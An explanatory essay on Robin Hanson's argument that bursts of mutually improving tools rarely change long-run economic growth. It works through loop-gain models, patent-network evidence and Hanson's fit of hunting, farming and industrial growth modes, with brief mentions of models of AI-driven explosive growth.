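# When tools that improve other tools change the long-run growth rate

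## Tools that improve other tools

People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the improved tools help improve the first ones. The economist Robin Hanson argued in "Fund UberTool?", a blog post of 12 November 2008, that sets of tools occasionally improve one another in rapid bursts. He argued that these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. The post's title comes from an imaginary company that hopes to set off such a burst in private. The post led into a debate about artificial intelligence (AI) between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted it as the opening chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

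### Aid, cycles and bursts

In Hanson's terms, tool type A *aids* tool type B when people use tools of type A to improve tools of type B. Using a hammer to make an identical hammer does not count as aid, because the second hammer is no better than the first. An *aid cycle* is a chain of aid that returns to its start. In Hanson's example, A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A.

A file and a chisel can be used to improve each other. A toolmaker straightens the edge of a chisel with a file, then uses the chisel to cut the teeth of a new file into soft steel before hardening it. A straighter edge cuts more even teeth, and a file with more even teeth gives the next chisel a straighter edge, so over a few rounds the toolmaker has used a file to make a better file. This improvement may not last long. Once the teeth are as even as the steel and the toolmaker's skill allow, repeating the cycle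 adds almost nothing.

Hanson thinks tools improve together especially quickly when the cycles are short and the aid is strong, and simple arithmetic supports this. If each trip round a cycle makes the tools 5 per cent better and takes one year, they are about 2.7 times as good after twenty years. If a trip takes four years, they are only 1.3 times as good. With weaker aid, so that a yearly trip adds 1 per cent, they are 1.2 times as good after twenty years. These figures hold only if every trip brings the same percentage gain, which stops being true when the toolmaker reaches the limits of the steel. Hanson calls a period of unusually fast improvement round a cycle a "storm", or more plainly, a burst of mutual improvement.

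The post does not list the three bursts. Its one footnote leads to an earlier post, *Meta Is Max* (Hanson, 2008), which names four innovations that visibly changed the pace of everything after them: animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. Animal brains came long before people, which leaves three for human history.

Hanson claims that world growth changed pace substantially no more than three times, and that bursts of mutual improvement among tools caused those changes. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, and even good estimates of past output bear mainly on the first. The second claim also counts the human brain as a tool, which is odd. Hanson's argument in *Meta Is Max* relied only on innovations that sped up other innovations and did not mention cycles.

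### A higher level and a faster rate

The count concerns growth rates, which are easy to confuse with levels. The level of output is how much an economy produces in a year, and its growth rate is the percentage by which that amount rises from one year to the next. An invention can raise the level once without changing the growth rate.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 1 per cent a year. Its output could rise once by 20 per cent and then grow at 1 per cent as before, or its growth rate could rise permanently from 1 to 2 per cent.

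| Years from the start | Growth stays at 1% | One-off gain of 20%, then 1% | Growth rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 19 | 121 | 145 | 146 |
| 100 | 270 | 325 | 724 |
| 200 | 732 | 878 | 5,248 |

For the first eighteen years, the economy with the one-off gain produces more. After a century, the economy with the faster growth rate produces more than twice as much as the other, and the gap keeps widening, while the one-off gain stays at 20 per cent.

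Suppose growth rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent for eighteen years and then falls back. The economy ends up about 19 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and it stays that much larger. In the long run, this looks the same as a one-off gain. A temporary burst of growth can therefore be dramatic and make a great many people richer without counting as one of Hanson's three.

Hanson argues that steady growth consists of an enormous number of small innovations, each of which raises output a little. Even large ones such as the computer need scores of supporting innovations before they have much effect. A growth rate of 1 per cent a year reflects how fast these small gains arrive, so the rate changes permanently only if that pace changes. Hanson describes the people at the start of each new era as improving faster than their predecessors. The first farmers, he writes, were "mainly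 just better at getting better faster", and hardly better at getting food than their immediate ancestors.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson cited a series by the economic historian Angus Maddison in which world output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003. Computers spread across the world in those years, but Hanson found no acceleration to credit to them or to any other technology. This is decent evidence that computers had not sped up world economic growth by 2003. It is weaker evidence that they did little, since growth might have slowed without them. Hanson himself says that innovators use up the easy ideas first, so something new has to keep arriving just to hold growth steady.

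### Measuring output across thousands of years

For comparisons over long periods, percentages become awkward and it is easier to use the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A good approximation is 70 years divided by the percentage rate: 70 years at 1 per cent, 35 years at 2 per cent. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69.)

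Hanson and most of his critics try to track *world product*, the value of everything the human economy produces in a year. Hanson's examples of these products are bananas, submarines and magazine articles. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world product at $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Doubling in nineteen years means growing about 3.7 per cent a year.

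No one kept accounts in 5000 BCE, so estimates for the distant past rely on a shortcut. It works because nearly everyone then lived in a *subsistence economy*, where extra output leads to a larger population.

Picture a valley that feeds 1,000 people, just. Someone introduces a better plough and the harvest rises by a fifth. For a while everybody eats better. More children survive, the population grows, and the larger harvest has to feed more mouths, until after some generations about 1,200 people live there at the old standard. Output per person is back where it started. Total output has risen by about a fifth, and so has the number of people. As long as this process has time to work, total output is roughly the population multiplied by a constant, and the two grow at the same rate. Whoever can count the people can estimate the output. (The plough was also a one-off gain. For the valley's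 population to keep growing, improvements have to keep coming.)

Roodman's earliest estimate of world product is $1.6 billion, for 10,000 BCE. He gets it by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400 each a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. He thinks most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. After that, multiplying population by a subsistence income no longer works, because output began to grow much faster than population, raising living standards.

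Output figures for early times can be no more reliable than the population estimates behind them. Many economists use the estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for the earlier periods.

The other catch is that "growth" in this debate means growth in total output, as *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) explains. Most people take "economic growth" to mean rising living standards, which are closer to output per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, reports that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Measured per person, the valley with the new plough did not grow at all, and thousands of years of farming produced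 almost no growth, although total output rose as farming supported many more people.

Using population as a proxy for output, one can estimate a doubling time even for hunter-gatherers. Hanson estimates that the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly 2 million years. This 400-fold increase took between eight and nine doublings, averaging around 230,000 years each, which he rounds to a quarter of a million. He gives a doubling time of about 900 years for the farming era and about 15 years for the industrial era. These three doubling times correspond to yearly growth rates of roughly 0.0003, 0.08 and 4.7 per cent.

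The differences are so large that moderate errors in the population estimates would not remove them. But the hunter-gatherer figure is an average between two endpoints, so it would be the same if the population had stayed flat for a million years and then risen sharply, or had crashed and recovered a dozen times. Hanson acknowledges that the figure assumes fairly steady growth in that era.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

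Growth at a constant percentage rate is *exponential*. The amount added grows every year because the same percentage applies to a larger total, but the doubling time stays the same. On a graph whose vertical axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

In *hyperbolic* growth the percentage rate itself rises as the total gets larger. Roodman writes both kinds in a single equation. If *y* is the size of the economy and *s* a positive constant, then

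growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

When *B* is 0, the growth rate is *s* whatever the economy's size, so growth is exponential. When *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Some writers use "hyperbolic" only for this case, but the curve reaches infinity at a finite date for any *B* above 0.

Adding up the doubling times makes this plain. Suppose *B* is 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The economy is then twice as large and grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and the next 125. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … never exceeds 2,000. The first ten doublings take about 1,998 years, and infinitely many more would have to fit into the last two. An exponential economy whose first doubling also took 1,000 years would have doubled only twice in those 2,000 years.

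A smaller *B* only delays this. With *B* at one half, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and all the doublings together take a little over 3,400 years. The time left until growth becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts concluded that growth would become infinite about 200 years after an economy reaches growth of 1 per cent a year. Its reading of the long-run data corresponds to a *B* of between 0.5 and 0.75, and the formula gives 200 years for the lower value (1 divided by 0.5 × 0.01) and about 133 for the higher.

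Nobody thinks an economy can become infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year, and has since fallen by half. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko expects population itself to peak around 2030. He also finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700, after a much slower period that began as exponential growth. A hyperbola has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity, but it may still describe the centuries before it fails, and we need data to tell whether it does.

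Both hyperbolic growth and a series of exponential eras, each much faster than the one before, accelerate over the long run. With separate eras, the growth rate stays flat for a long time and then jumps, while with hyperbolic growth it rises whenever the economy grows. Good yearly figures for the last ten thousand years would make it easy to tell which pattern occurred, but for most of that time there are only a few rough estimates, centuries or even millennia apart.

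### Four readings of the record

Hanson thinks world growth sped up in a few separate steps, with long stretches of steady growth between them, and *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a statistical model of that shape. Roodman explores a reading in which growth accelerates smoothly because a larger economy innovates more, and farming and industry are small deviations from the curve. Garfinkel thinks the evidence supports only one clear rise in the growth rate, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and that nobody knows much about what came before. Yudkowsky rejects the yardstick. He replied to Hanson's post that farming "sets too low a standard", and in the exchange that followed he focused on how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, which figures for world product do not measure.

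## When a loop of improving tools speeds up a whole economy

The file and the chisel stopped improving because the steel limited how good they could get. Many tools have no such sharp limit but become harder to improve as they get better. A loop of such tools may speed up, settle or fade, depending on how strongly the tools aid one another and how fast the work gets harder. A small model makes this relationship exact, though its numbers are invented for illustration and not fitted to real files or chisels.

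### Two tools that improve each other

Let *F* be the quality of files and *C* the quality of chisels, each as a multiple of its quality at the start. Let *E* be research effort, the number of people working to improve each tool. Better chisels speed up the improvement of files, and so do more people. Better files slow it down, because the easy improvements have gone. The same holds for chisels, with the roles swapped:

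growth rate of *F* = *k* × *E* × *C*^*b* ÷ *F*^*β*

growth rate of *C* = *k* × *E* × *F*^*b* ÷ *C*^*β*

The constant *k* only sets the speed at the start. The exponent *b* measures how strongly better chisels speed up the improvement of files. If *b* is 0.8, chisels twice as good make files improve 74 per cent faster. The exponent *β* measures diminishing returns. If *β* is 1, files twice as good improve half as fast, other things equal.

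If both tools start equal they stay equal, and both improve at the same rate *g*. To see how *g* changes, note that when quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and an exponent multiplies the growth rate of whatever it sits on. Effort growing at rate *n* therefore contributes *n*, the other tool contributes *b* × *g*, and the tool's own quality takes away *β* × *g*:

growth rate of *g* = *n* + *b* × *g* − *β* × *g*

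The left-hand side is a percentage change in a percentage. If *g* goes from 5 per cent to 5.05 per cent in a year, *g* has grown by 1 per cent.

*β* stays at 1 from here on, and effort grows by 1 per cent a year. Without mutual aid (*b* = 0), the tools end up improving by 1 per cent a year, because any faster improvement outruns the growth in effort and slows down again. With *b* at 0.8, the aid cancels four-fifths of the drag. Growth then settles at 5 per cent a year, where the remaining fifth of *g* equals the 1 per cent growth in effort.

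This loop cannot sustain a steady growth rate on its own. If effort stops growing, the drag outweighs the aid, and growth falls from 5 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent after 100 years and 1.25 per cent after another 200. The tools still improve without limit, but at an ever lower percentage rate. They are 32 times as good as at the start after one century and 243 times as good after two.

With *b* at 1.2 and constant effort, each gain makes the next one come faster. The growth rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent in the first 50 years and becomes infinite at year 100. This is the hyperbolic curve of Roodman's equation, whose exponent is *b* − *β*, here 0.2.

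| Years from the start | *b* = 0.8, effort grows 1% a year | *b* = 0.8, constant effort | *b* = 1.2, constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 90 | 5% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 2.5% | infinite |

So a loop too weak to sustain itself can still permanently raise growth, from 1 to 5 per cent in this example, if something outside the loop keeps effort growing. Tools that don't improve each other also get better by 5 per cent a year if effort grows by 5 per cent a year. A jump from 1 to 5 per cent in the historical record therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether tools began to improve each other more or the number of people improving them began to grow faster.

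The growth rate also adjusts slowly. With *b* at 0.8 and effort growing by 1 per cent a year, tools that start out improving by 1 per cent a year take about 140 years to reach 2.5 per cent and about 280 to reach 4. If the number of toolmakers suddenly doubles once growth has settled at 5 per cent, and then goes on growing by 1 per cent a year, growth in the tools jumps to 10 per cent and drifts back towards 5, but a century later it is still 6.1 per cent. In the long run the growth rate is unchanged, and the tools are 32 times as good as they would have been without the doubling. A historian with data for only that century could easily mistake this one-off gain for a new long-run growth rate.

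Full growth models behave similarly. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which models saving and research together, population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly set levels. Growth in that model may not settle smoothly. A large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation drops sharply and the stock shrinks. Innovation then becomes easier again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction.

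### Loop gain

In practice, two tools rarely aid each other equally. Whether an unequal loop sustains itself depends on its *loop gain*, which is the product of the strengths of aid around the cycle divided by the product of the drags. The gain is 0.64 for the pair with *b* at 0.8 and 1.44 for the pair with *b* at 1.2. If chisels aid files with a strength of 2 but files aid chisels with a strength of only 0.4, the gain is 0.8, and the loop fades once effort stops growing, despite the strong first link. A loop with a gain above 1 accelerates without outside help. Yudkowsky likened this threshold to the point at which a nuclear reactor sustains its own chain reaction.

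When a cycle stands alone, multiplying the strengths around it is enough to tell whether it accelerates, but most tools belong to many cycles at once. Suppose each of three tools aids the other two with a strength of 0.6, and every drag is 1. The loop gain is 0.36 for any pair and about 0.22 for a cycle through all three, so no cycle would accelerate on its own. But each tool receives 0.6 from each of the other two, 1.2 in all, so the three accelerate just as the pair with *b* at 1.2 did.

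The general test uses a square table of numbers, the aid matrix, with a row for each tool that receives aid and a column for each tool that gives it. The test divides each row by the drag on that row's tool. If a small improvement then passes through the table repeatedly, with each round of improvements causing the next, the total in the long run grows or shrinks by a fixed factor per round, on average. This factor is the largest *eigenvalue* of the resulting matrix. If it exceeds 1, the network accelerates with constant effort. For a cycle on its own, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when the loop gain does.

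*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI laboratories, which copy one another's ideas, share software and recruit from the same people. The laboratories together can be above the threshold even when each laboratory's own loop is below it.

A whole economy could also cross the threshold because many ordinary links each became slightly stronger. There would then be no single remarkable cycle to find, unlike in the burst Hanson imagines, where a particular set of tools happens to meet unusually favourable conditions.

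### One stock of ideas

Economists usually work with something simpler than a network of tools. They treat all useful knowledge as a single stock, *N*, which researchers, *L* in number, add to each year. The rule for how much they add is an *idea production function*:

new ideas per year = *a* × *L* × *N*^*φ*

Dividing by *N* gives the growth rate of ideas, *a* × *L* × *N*^(*φ* − 1). This has the same form as the growth rate in the symmetric file-and-chisel model, with *φ* − 1 in place of *b* − *β*. When *φ* is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, the growth rate of ideas settles at *n* ÷ (1 − *φ*).

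The economist Ryo Horii explains in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) that many growth models set *φ* at exactly 1 because, with a constant number of researchers, no other value gives steady growth. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this value was "completely arbitrary". In Horii's account, Jones thought 0 was the most natural value, but that *φ* could be higher because of a "better tools" effect or negative because researchers find the best ideas first. Jones thought it reasonable to assume a value below 1. The better-tools effect is essentially Hanson's aid, averaged over everything people know.

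Evidence from the last century supports Jones. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the number of researchers grew exponentially over about 80 years while output per person in the leading economies grew at a constant rate. If *φ* were 1, growth should have sped up as the number of researchers rose. The measured decline in research productivity also supports Jones. If ideas drive growth in output per person, the loop gain of the modern economy has been below 1, and the growing number of researchers has kept growth going.

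Even in Jones's solution, growth stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing at an exactly constant rate, and there is no reason why it should. Research effort may also depend on the tools themselves, because better tools raise output, which funds research. According to Davidson, for most of history more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas.

The file-and-chisel model can include this effect. If every 1 per cent improvement in the tools attracts 0.3 per cent more effort, that adds 0.3 to the strength of aid. A pair with *b* at 0.8 then behaves like a pair with *b* at 1.1, and accelerates. So a loop that looks too weak when the tools are considered alone can pass the threshold once the money and people it attracts are counted.

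Two recent models of AI research include this wider loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds up three channels and compares the sum with 1. In the central channel, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems speed up work on algorithms. The strength of this channel is a loop gain as defined here, the product of the two effects divided by the drag on further algorithmic progress. The other two channels run through economic output, which pays for training, data and the computing power used in research. Including them requires estimating five more quantities, which makes the full condition hard to check.

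### What patents have measured

In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Ernest Liu and Song Ma (2023) put a complete aid matrix into a growth model. Each entry gives the percentage by which 1 per cent more knowledge in one field raises the productivity of research in another. They assume that each row adds up to 1 and that every field has a drag of 1, so the largest eigenvalue is exactly at the threshold and a fixed number of scientists produces steady growth. In an extension, they raise the drag to 1 + *κ*. Knowledge then eventually grows at the growth rate of the number of scientists divided by *κ*. If *κ* is 0.2 and the number of scientists grows by 1 per cent a year, knowledge grows by 5 per cent a year, as in the files and chisels example.

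In their equation, the growth rate depends on the logarithm of knowledge, so growth in a network above the threshold would accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date. The file-and-chisel model has the same threshold, but it predicts that growth above it would become infinite on a particular date. That prediction depends on the choice of formula, and no data on tools has settled which formula is right.

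To fill in the matrix, Liu and Ma used the citations in more than 36 million patents, sorted into 131 technology classes. Medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central classes, those whose advances help the most other fields directly or indirectly. For the United States, they calculate that moving researchers towards the best allocation would be worth as much as permanently raising consumption by about 8 per cent. However, the entries in their matrix are shares of citations, and the shares in a row add up to 1 whether the fields help one another a great deal or hardly at all. The data therefore show which fields help which, but not how strong that help is in total, so we cannot use them to determine which side of the threshold the real network is on.

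*Innovation Network* (Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr, 2016) comes closer to measuring strength. It used 1.8 million American patents to map which fields cited which before 1995. From this map and earlier patenting in the cited fields, it predicted how much each field would patent between 1995 and 2004. Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology were patented at similar rates in 1975–1984. Coatings drew heavily on a branch of chemistry that then expanded quickly, while nuclear and X-ray work drew on electrical measurement and testing, which expanded much less. After 1995, patenting grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

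Across 36 broad fields, excluding citations within a field, 10 per cent more predicted patenting went with 8 per cent more actual patenting. Across 353 narrower classes, after adjusting for each class's usual size and general swings in patenting, the 8 per cent figure fell to between 3 and 4 per cent. Growth in the fields that a technology draws on predicted its later patenting, but growth in the fields that draw on it did not have the same effect. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from demand or from booms shared by neighbouring fields.

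Acemoglu and his colleagues counted patents, and a patent may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one, so the 8 per cent does not mean that *b* is 0.8. If each new patent adds less than the last, patenting can continue at the same rate while the tools improve more and more slowly. Estimating loop gain would require measuring the quality of the tools on both sides of each link and estimating the drag separately.

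Patent data suggest that cycles are common. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) linked one technology class to another when regions strong in the first later became strong in the second more often than chance would predict. They then looked for groups of classes connected by closed chains of these links. In the early 1980s, classes in or fed by these cycles accounted for about a tenth of patents. By the last decade of the data, which end in 2011, they accounted for almost 80 per cent of patents and made up about half of all classes.

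The links record which technology tends to come first within a region, but don't establish that people used one technology to improve another. Even if every link is real, a cycle may not be self-sustaining. The simple equation that Napolitano and colleagues use to interpret their network has no diminishing returns, so any closed cycle in it grows exponentially. With diminishing returns, a cycle can exist and add almost nothing. Much of the spread they report also falls between 1950 and 2003, when world output grew at a fairly steady rate in the series Hanson cited.

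### Short cycles and strong aid

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson gives two conditions for a fast burst, one about the strength of the aid and one about the length of the cycle. In the model, strong aid has the effect he expects, but the length of the cycle has no effect by itself. If four tools form a ring, each aiding the next with a strength of 0.8, and effort grows by 1 per cent a year, growth settles at 5 per cent, as it did with two tools.

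A longer chain has more places for a weak link. Two tools that help each other with a strength of 1.2 have a gain of 1.44, so they accelerate. A ring of four tools with three links of 1.2 and one of 0.5 has a gain of 0.86, so it needs outside help.

A longer chain also tends to take more time, so the same gain per trip around the loop arrives less often. Delays in real research can be long. Acemoglu and colleagues traced each patent's influence for ten years after the invention, and they expect a slowdown in research in one period to have effects years later. But most citations in their data stay within the citing field, so the shortest possible loop, in which a field builds on its own results, is also very common.

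Delay doesn't change the loop gain. At any speed, a loop with a gain above 1 eventually accelerates, and one with a gain below 1 fades when effort stops growing. But delay does mean that growth can keep climbing without ever becoming infinite. If toolmakers must always make this year's files with last year's chisels, the files can only be finitely better by the end of the year, and so can the next chisels. Of Hanson's two conditions, strong aid therefore determines whether a burst can sustain itself, and short cycles determine whether anyone alive at its start will see much of it.

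### From better tools to a larger economy

So far, *g* has meant the rate at which tools improve. World product will grow faster only if the improvement reaches most of what people produce.

Suppose a sector that produces 1 per cent of output grows by 10 per cent a year while everything else grows by 1 per cent, and total output is the sum of the two. The fast sector reaches half of total output in about 51 years (54 if growth compounds once a year instead of continuously).

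| Years from the start | Fast sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 51 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 75 | 90% | 9.1% |

The acceleration barely shows in the economy's total output for a generation. If the burst of growth ends after 20 years and the sector returns to 1 per cent growth, the only lasting effect is a one-off gain of about 5 per cent.

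Simple addition gives the fast sector too much weight, because it counts the millionth file as worth as much as the first. Horii points out that official statistics compare the quantities produced in neighbouring years at the same prices, so what each product adds to measured growth depends on how much people spend on it. As a product gets cheaper, its weight rises only if people buy so much more that they spend a larger share of their money on it. Horii uses this to describe an economy whose measured growth holds steady without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of its products. A constant number of new products arrives each year, older ones get cheaper, and people keep shifting their spending to the newer ones.

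Whether spending moves towards an improving product depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two things buyers use when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a fall in the price of one raises its share of spending. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the cheaper one's share falls because buyers still want the scarcer one.

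Take two equally weighted inputs with an elasticity of 0.5. Let *X* be the quantity of the improving input, adjusted for quality, and *Z* the quantity of the other. One standard formula for this case is

output = 2 ÷ (1/*X* + 1/*Z*)

When both inputs, *X* and *Z*, are 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* raises output to 1.33, making it ten times as large raises output to 1.82, and making it a hundred times as large raises output to 1.98. As *X* improves without limit, output only approaches 2, because 1/*X* approaches zero while 1/*Z* stays the same. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in *X* adds 0.5 per cent to output, but once *X* has grown tenfold, it adds only about 0.09 per cent.

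The ceiling depends on how much of the economy the improvement reaches. If the improving input starts with a weight of 1 per cent instead of half, unlimited improvement raises output by only about 1 per cent, while a starting weight of 90 per cent lets output rise tenfold. The same small sector growing at 10 per cent a year could therefore make up half the economy after 51 years or leave the economy about 1 per cent larger, depending on how well its product replaces everything else.

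If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weights, output grows at half the rate of the improving input for as long as the improvement lasts, with no ceiling. At an elasticity of 2, output growth approaches the full rate of the improving input. The elasticity can change over time, since people can rearrange production over a century in ways they could not manage in a year. A loop that improves the scarce input too can avoid the ceiling.

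Research also relies on complementary inputs. Better chisels help a file-maker less and less if the steel stays the same, so *b* may fall as the chisels improve, and a loop that began above the threshold can fall below it. Davidson treats a similar bottleneck as an objection to explosive growth from AI, since a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back everything else.

### Four tests for a historical episode

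Farming, industry and every lesser burst can be put to the same four tests.

1. *Loop gain.* Did the tools aid one another strongly enough to overcome diminishing returns with constant effort? The best evidence would be improvement that sped up while the number of people working on it stayed the same. Where their number was growing, the next thing to find out is whether the tools themselves caused that growth, for instance by feeding more people.

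2. *Time before exhaustion.* How long did the tools keep improving unusually fast? A small sector needs decades of rapid growth before it carries much weight in the total. A growth rate that rises and then drifts back over a century or two may be no more than a very large one-off gain.

3. *Share of the economy reached.* How much of what people produced did the improved tools affect, counting the industries that used them as well as the workshops that made them? A tool used in most production can matter a great deal even if toolmaking itself stays small.

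4. *Substitution.* Could the improved product take the place of whatever remained scarce, such as land, labour or fuel? Spending gives a useful hint. If people spent a shrinking share of their income on the product as it got cheaper, something else was probably holding output back.

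## The view that only three such loops changed the growth rate

Hanson's main evidence for his count comes from estimates of world product, not from evidence about tools. In his paper on exponential modes, which he began in 1998 and revised until the end of 2000, he tried to reproduce two million years of these estimates with a few steady growth rates. He ended up with three, for hunting, farming and industry. The idea that bursts of mutual improvement caused the jumps between them came later, in the 2008 post.

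The numbers moved a little between versions. Those below come from the version of May 2000 unless the text gives another date.

### Fifty-four points

Hanson started from a series of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, which runs from one million BCE to 2000. For the last century or two, De Long had estimates of output. For earlier periods he had only population estimates, so he inferred output per person from population growth, using a simple relation that seems to hold when people are poor. The series therefore follows population closely for most of its length. It measures each year's output by the number of people that output could support at subsistence.

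For dates before 10,000 BCE, De Long used forty-year-old speculations by a single author. Hanson replaced these with two newer figures, about 10,000 people around two million BCE, from genetic studies, and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. His series then had 54 data points. AI Impacts, which used De Long's series for its own analysis, mentions Hanson's complaint about the early figures but doubts that they affect its conclusions.

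They do affect Hanson's, because his entire hunting era depends on those two figures and the 4 million people usually assumed for 10,000 BCE. The population doubles about every 221,000 years between the first two dates and about every 247,000 years between 750,000 and 10,000 BCE. These rates are close enough that a single exponential passes near all three points. But the geneticists behind the earliest figure said only that they could not reject exponential growth, which is much weaker than finding it.

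An earlier version of Hanson's table shows how much the choice of data matters. The March 2000 version, as copied into a mailing-list discussion, listed a doubling time of 130,000 years for hunting. In April Hanson announced a substantial revision using more recent estimates of prehistoric population, and by May the figure was 224,000 years. The doubling times for farming and industry hardly changed.

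### Joining one era to the next

The simplest model treats world product as a sum of exponential terms, one for each era, each growing at a constant rate from the beginning. The growth rate of the total therefore rises from the slow term's rate towards the fast term's, as it did with the small sector growing at 10 per cent a year.

Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit this way. The average error was 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which also became infinite in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't match any recognised era. It seemed to be needed only because the move from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of the farming and industry terms would allow.

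So Hanson tried a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. It joins an old term *x* and a new term *y* like this:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition, and two terms of size 1 give an output of 2. When *a* is 2.4, the same two terms give only 1.33, as if they interfered with each other. When *a* is 0.5, they give 4, as if they reinforced each other. The value of *a* also determines how quickly growth switches to the faster rate. The switch is sharp when *a* is high and extremely slow when *a* is just above 0.

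This formula needed only three terms, and its average error was slightly lower, at 1.7 per cent. Hanson preferred it. The table gives both fits from May 2000.

| Era | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
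| (no clear era) | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson concluded that farming had mostly substituted for hunting, which makes sense because the two competed for the same land and labour. He also concluded that industry had complemented farming. Better farming released workers for industry, and industrial technology was often useful on farms.

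In the CES fit, the transition to farming takes longer in years than the transition to industry, but it is much sharper when measured in doubling times. Growth in this fit is a weighted average of the old and new rates. The weight on farming rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three of farming's doubling times. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 68 of industry's doubling times.

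Hanson uses "complement" more loosely than the definition introduced with the elasticity of substitution. He calls two eras complements whenever *a* is below 1, meaning they do better together than simple addition would give. An *a* of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.1, which an economist would normally count as weak substitution. The fit therefore shows that the changeover was gradual, and Hanson offers complementarity as a reason, but the fit does not show that industry and farming needed each other the way a file-maker needs steel.

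The names are also hard to take literally. In the CES fit, the industry term does not overtake the farming term until 2020, long after farming in the everyday sense had become a small part of the world economy. Hanson admits that much of the non-farming economy therefore has to count as part of the "old" mode. He looked instead for things that were growing at the new speed before the whole economy was. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. This suggested to him, though "only weakly", that the new mode was a way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas farmers had spread seeds and objects from neighbour to neighbour.

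Journals are a candidate loop because researchers use published results to produce more results. But a matching doubling time is weak evidence. Hanson's list contains doubling times from 10 to 20 years, and his two fits put industry's at 6.3 and 15 years, so something on the list was bound to be close to one of them.

### Why an economy would change mode at all

Many things grow faster than the economy. Hanson thinks they nearly always slow down because the size of the total economy limits them. A booming industry, for example, runs out of customers, workers or materials. Very rarely, a fast-growing process changes the rest of the economy so thoroughly that the whole economy begins to grow at the new rate. On this view, thousands of inventions that history books treat as major either made little difference to the growth rate or were part of what the existing growth mode was going to produce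 anyway.

Hanson suggests that faster growth did not begin earlier because a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum scale, whether in size, density or level of technology. For example, a village cannot support a scientific journal. He also suggests that luck may play a part, with the number of chances to discover a new mode proportional to the size of the economy. Either way, a transition should come at roughly a particular scale of output. When he plotted growth rates against the size of the economy, the points formed a rough staircase, and he read the edge of each step as the size at which the next mode became workable.

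Minimum scale fits well with the idea of loop gain. A larger economy can keep more specialised toolmakers busy, which could strengthen the links between their tools until a loop that used to fade sustains itself. Hanson doesn't make this connection, and it couldn't be tested with his 54 data points.

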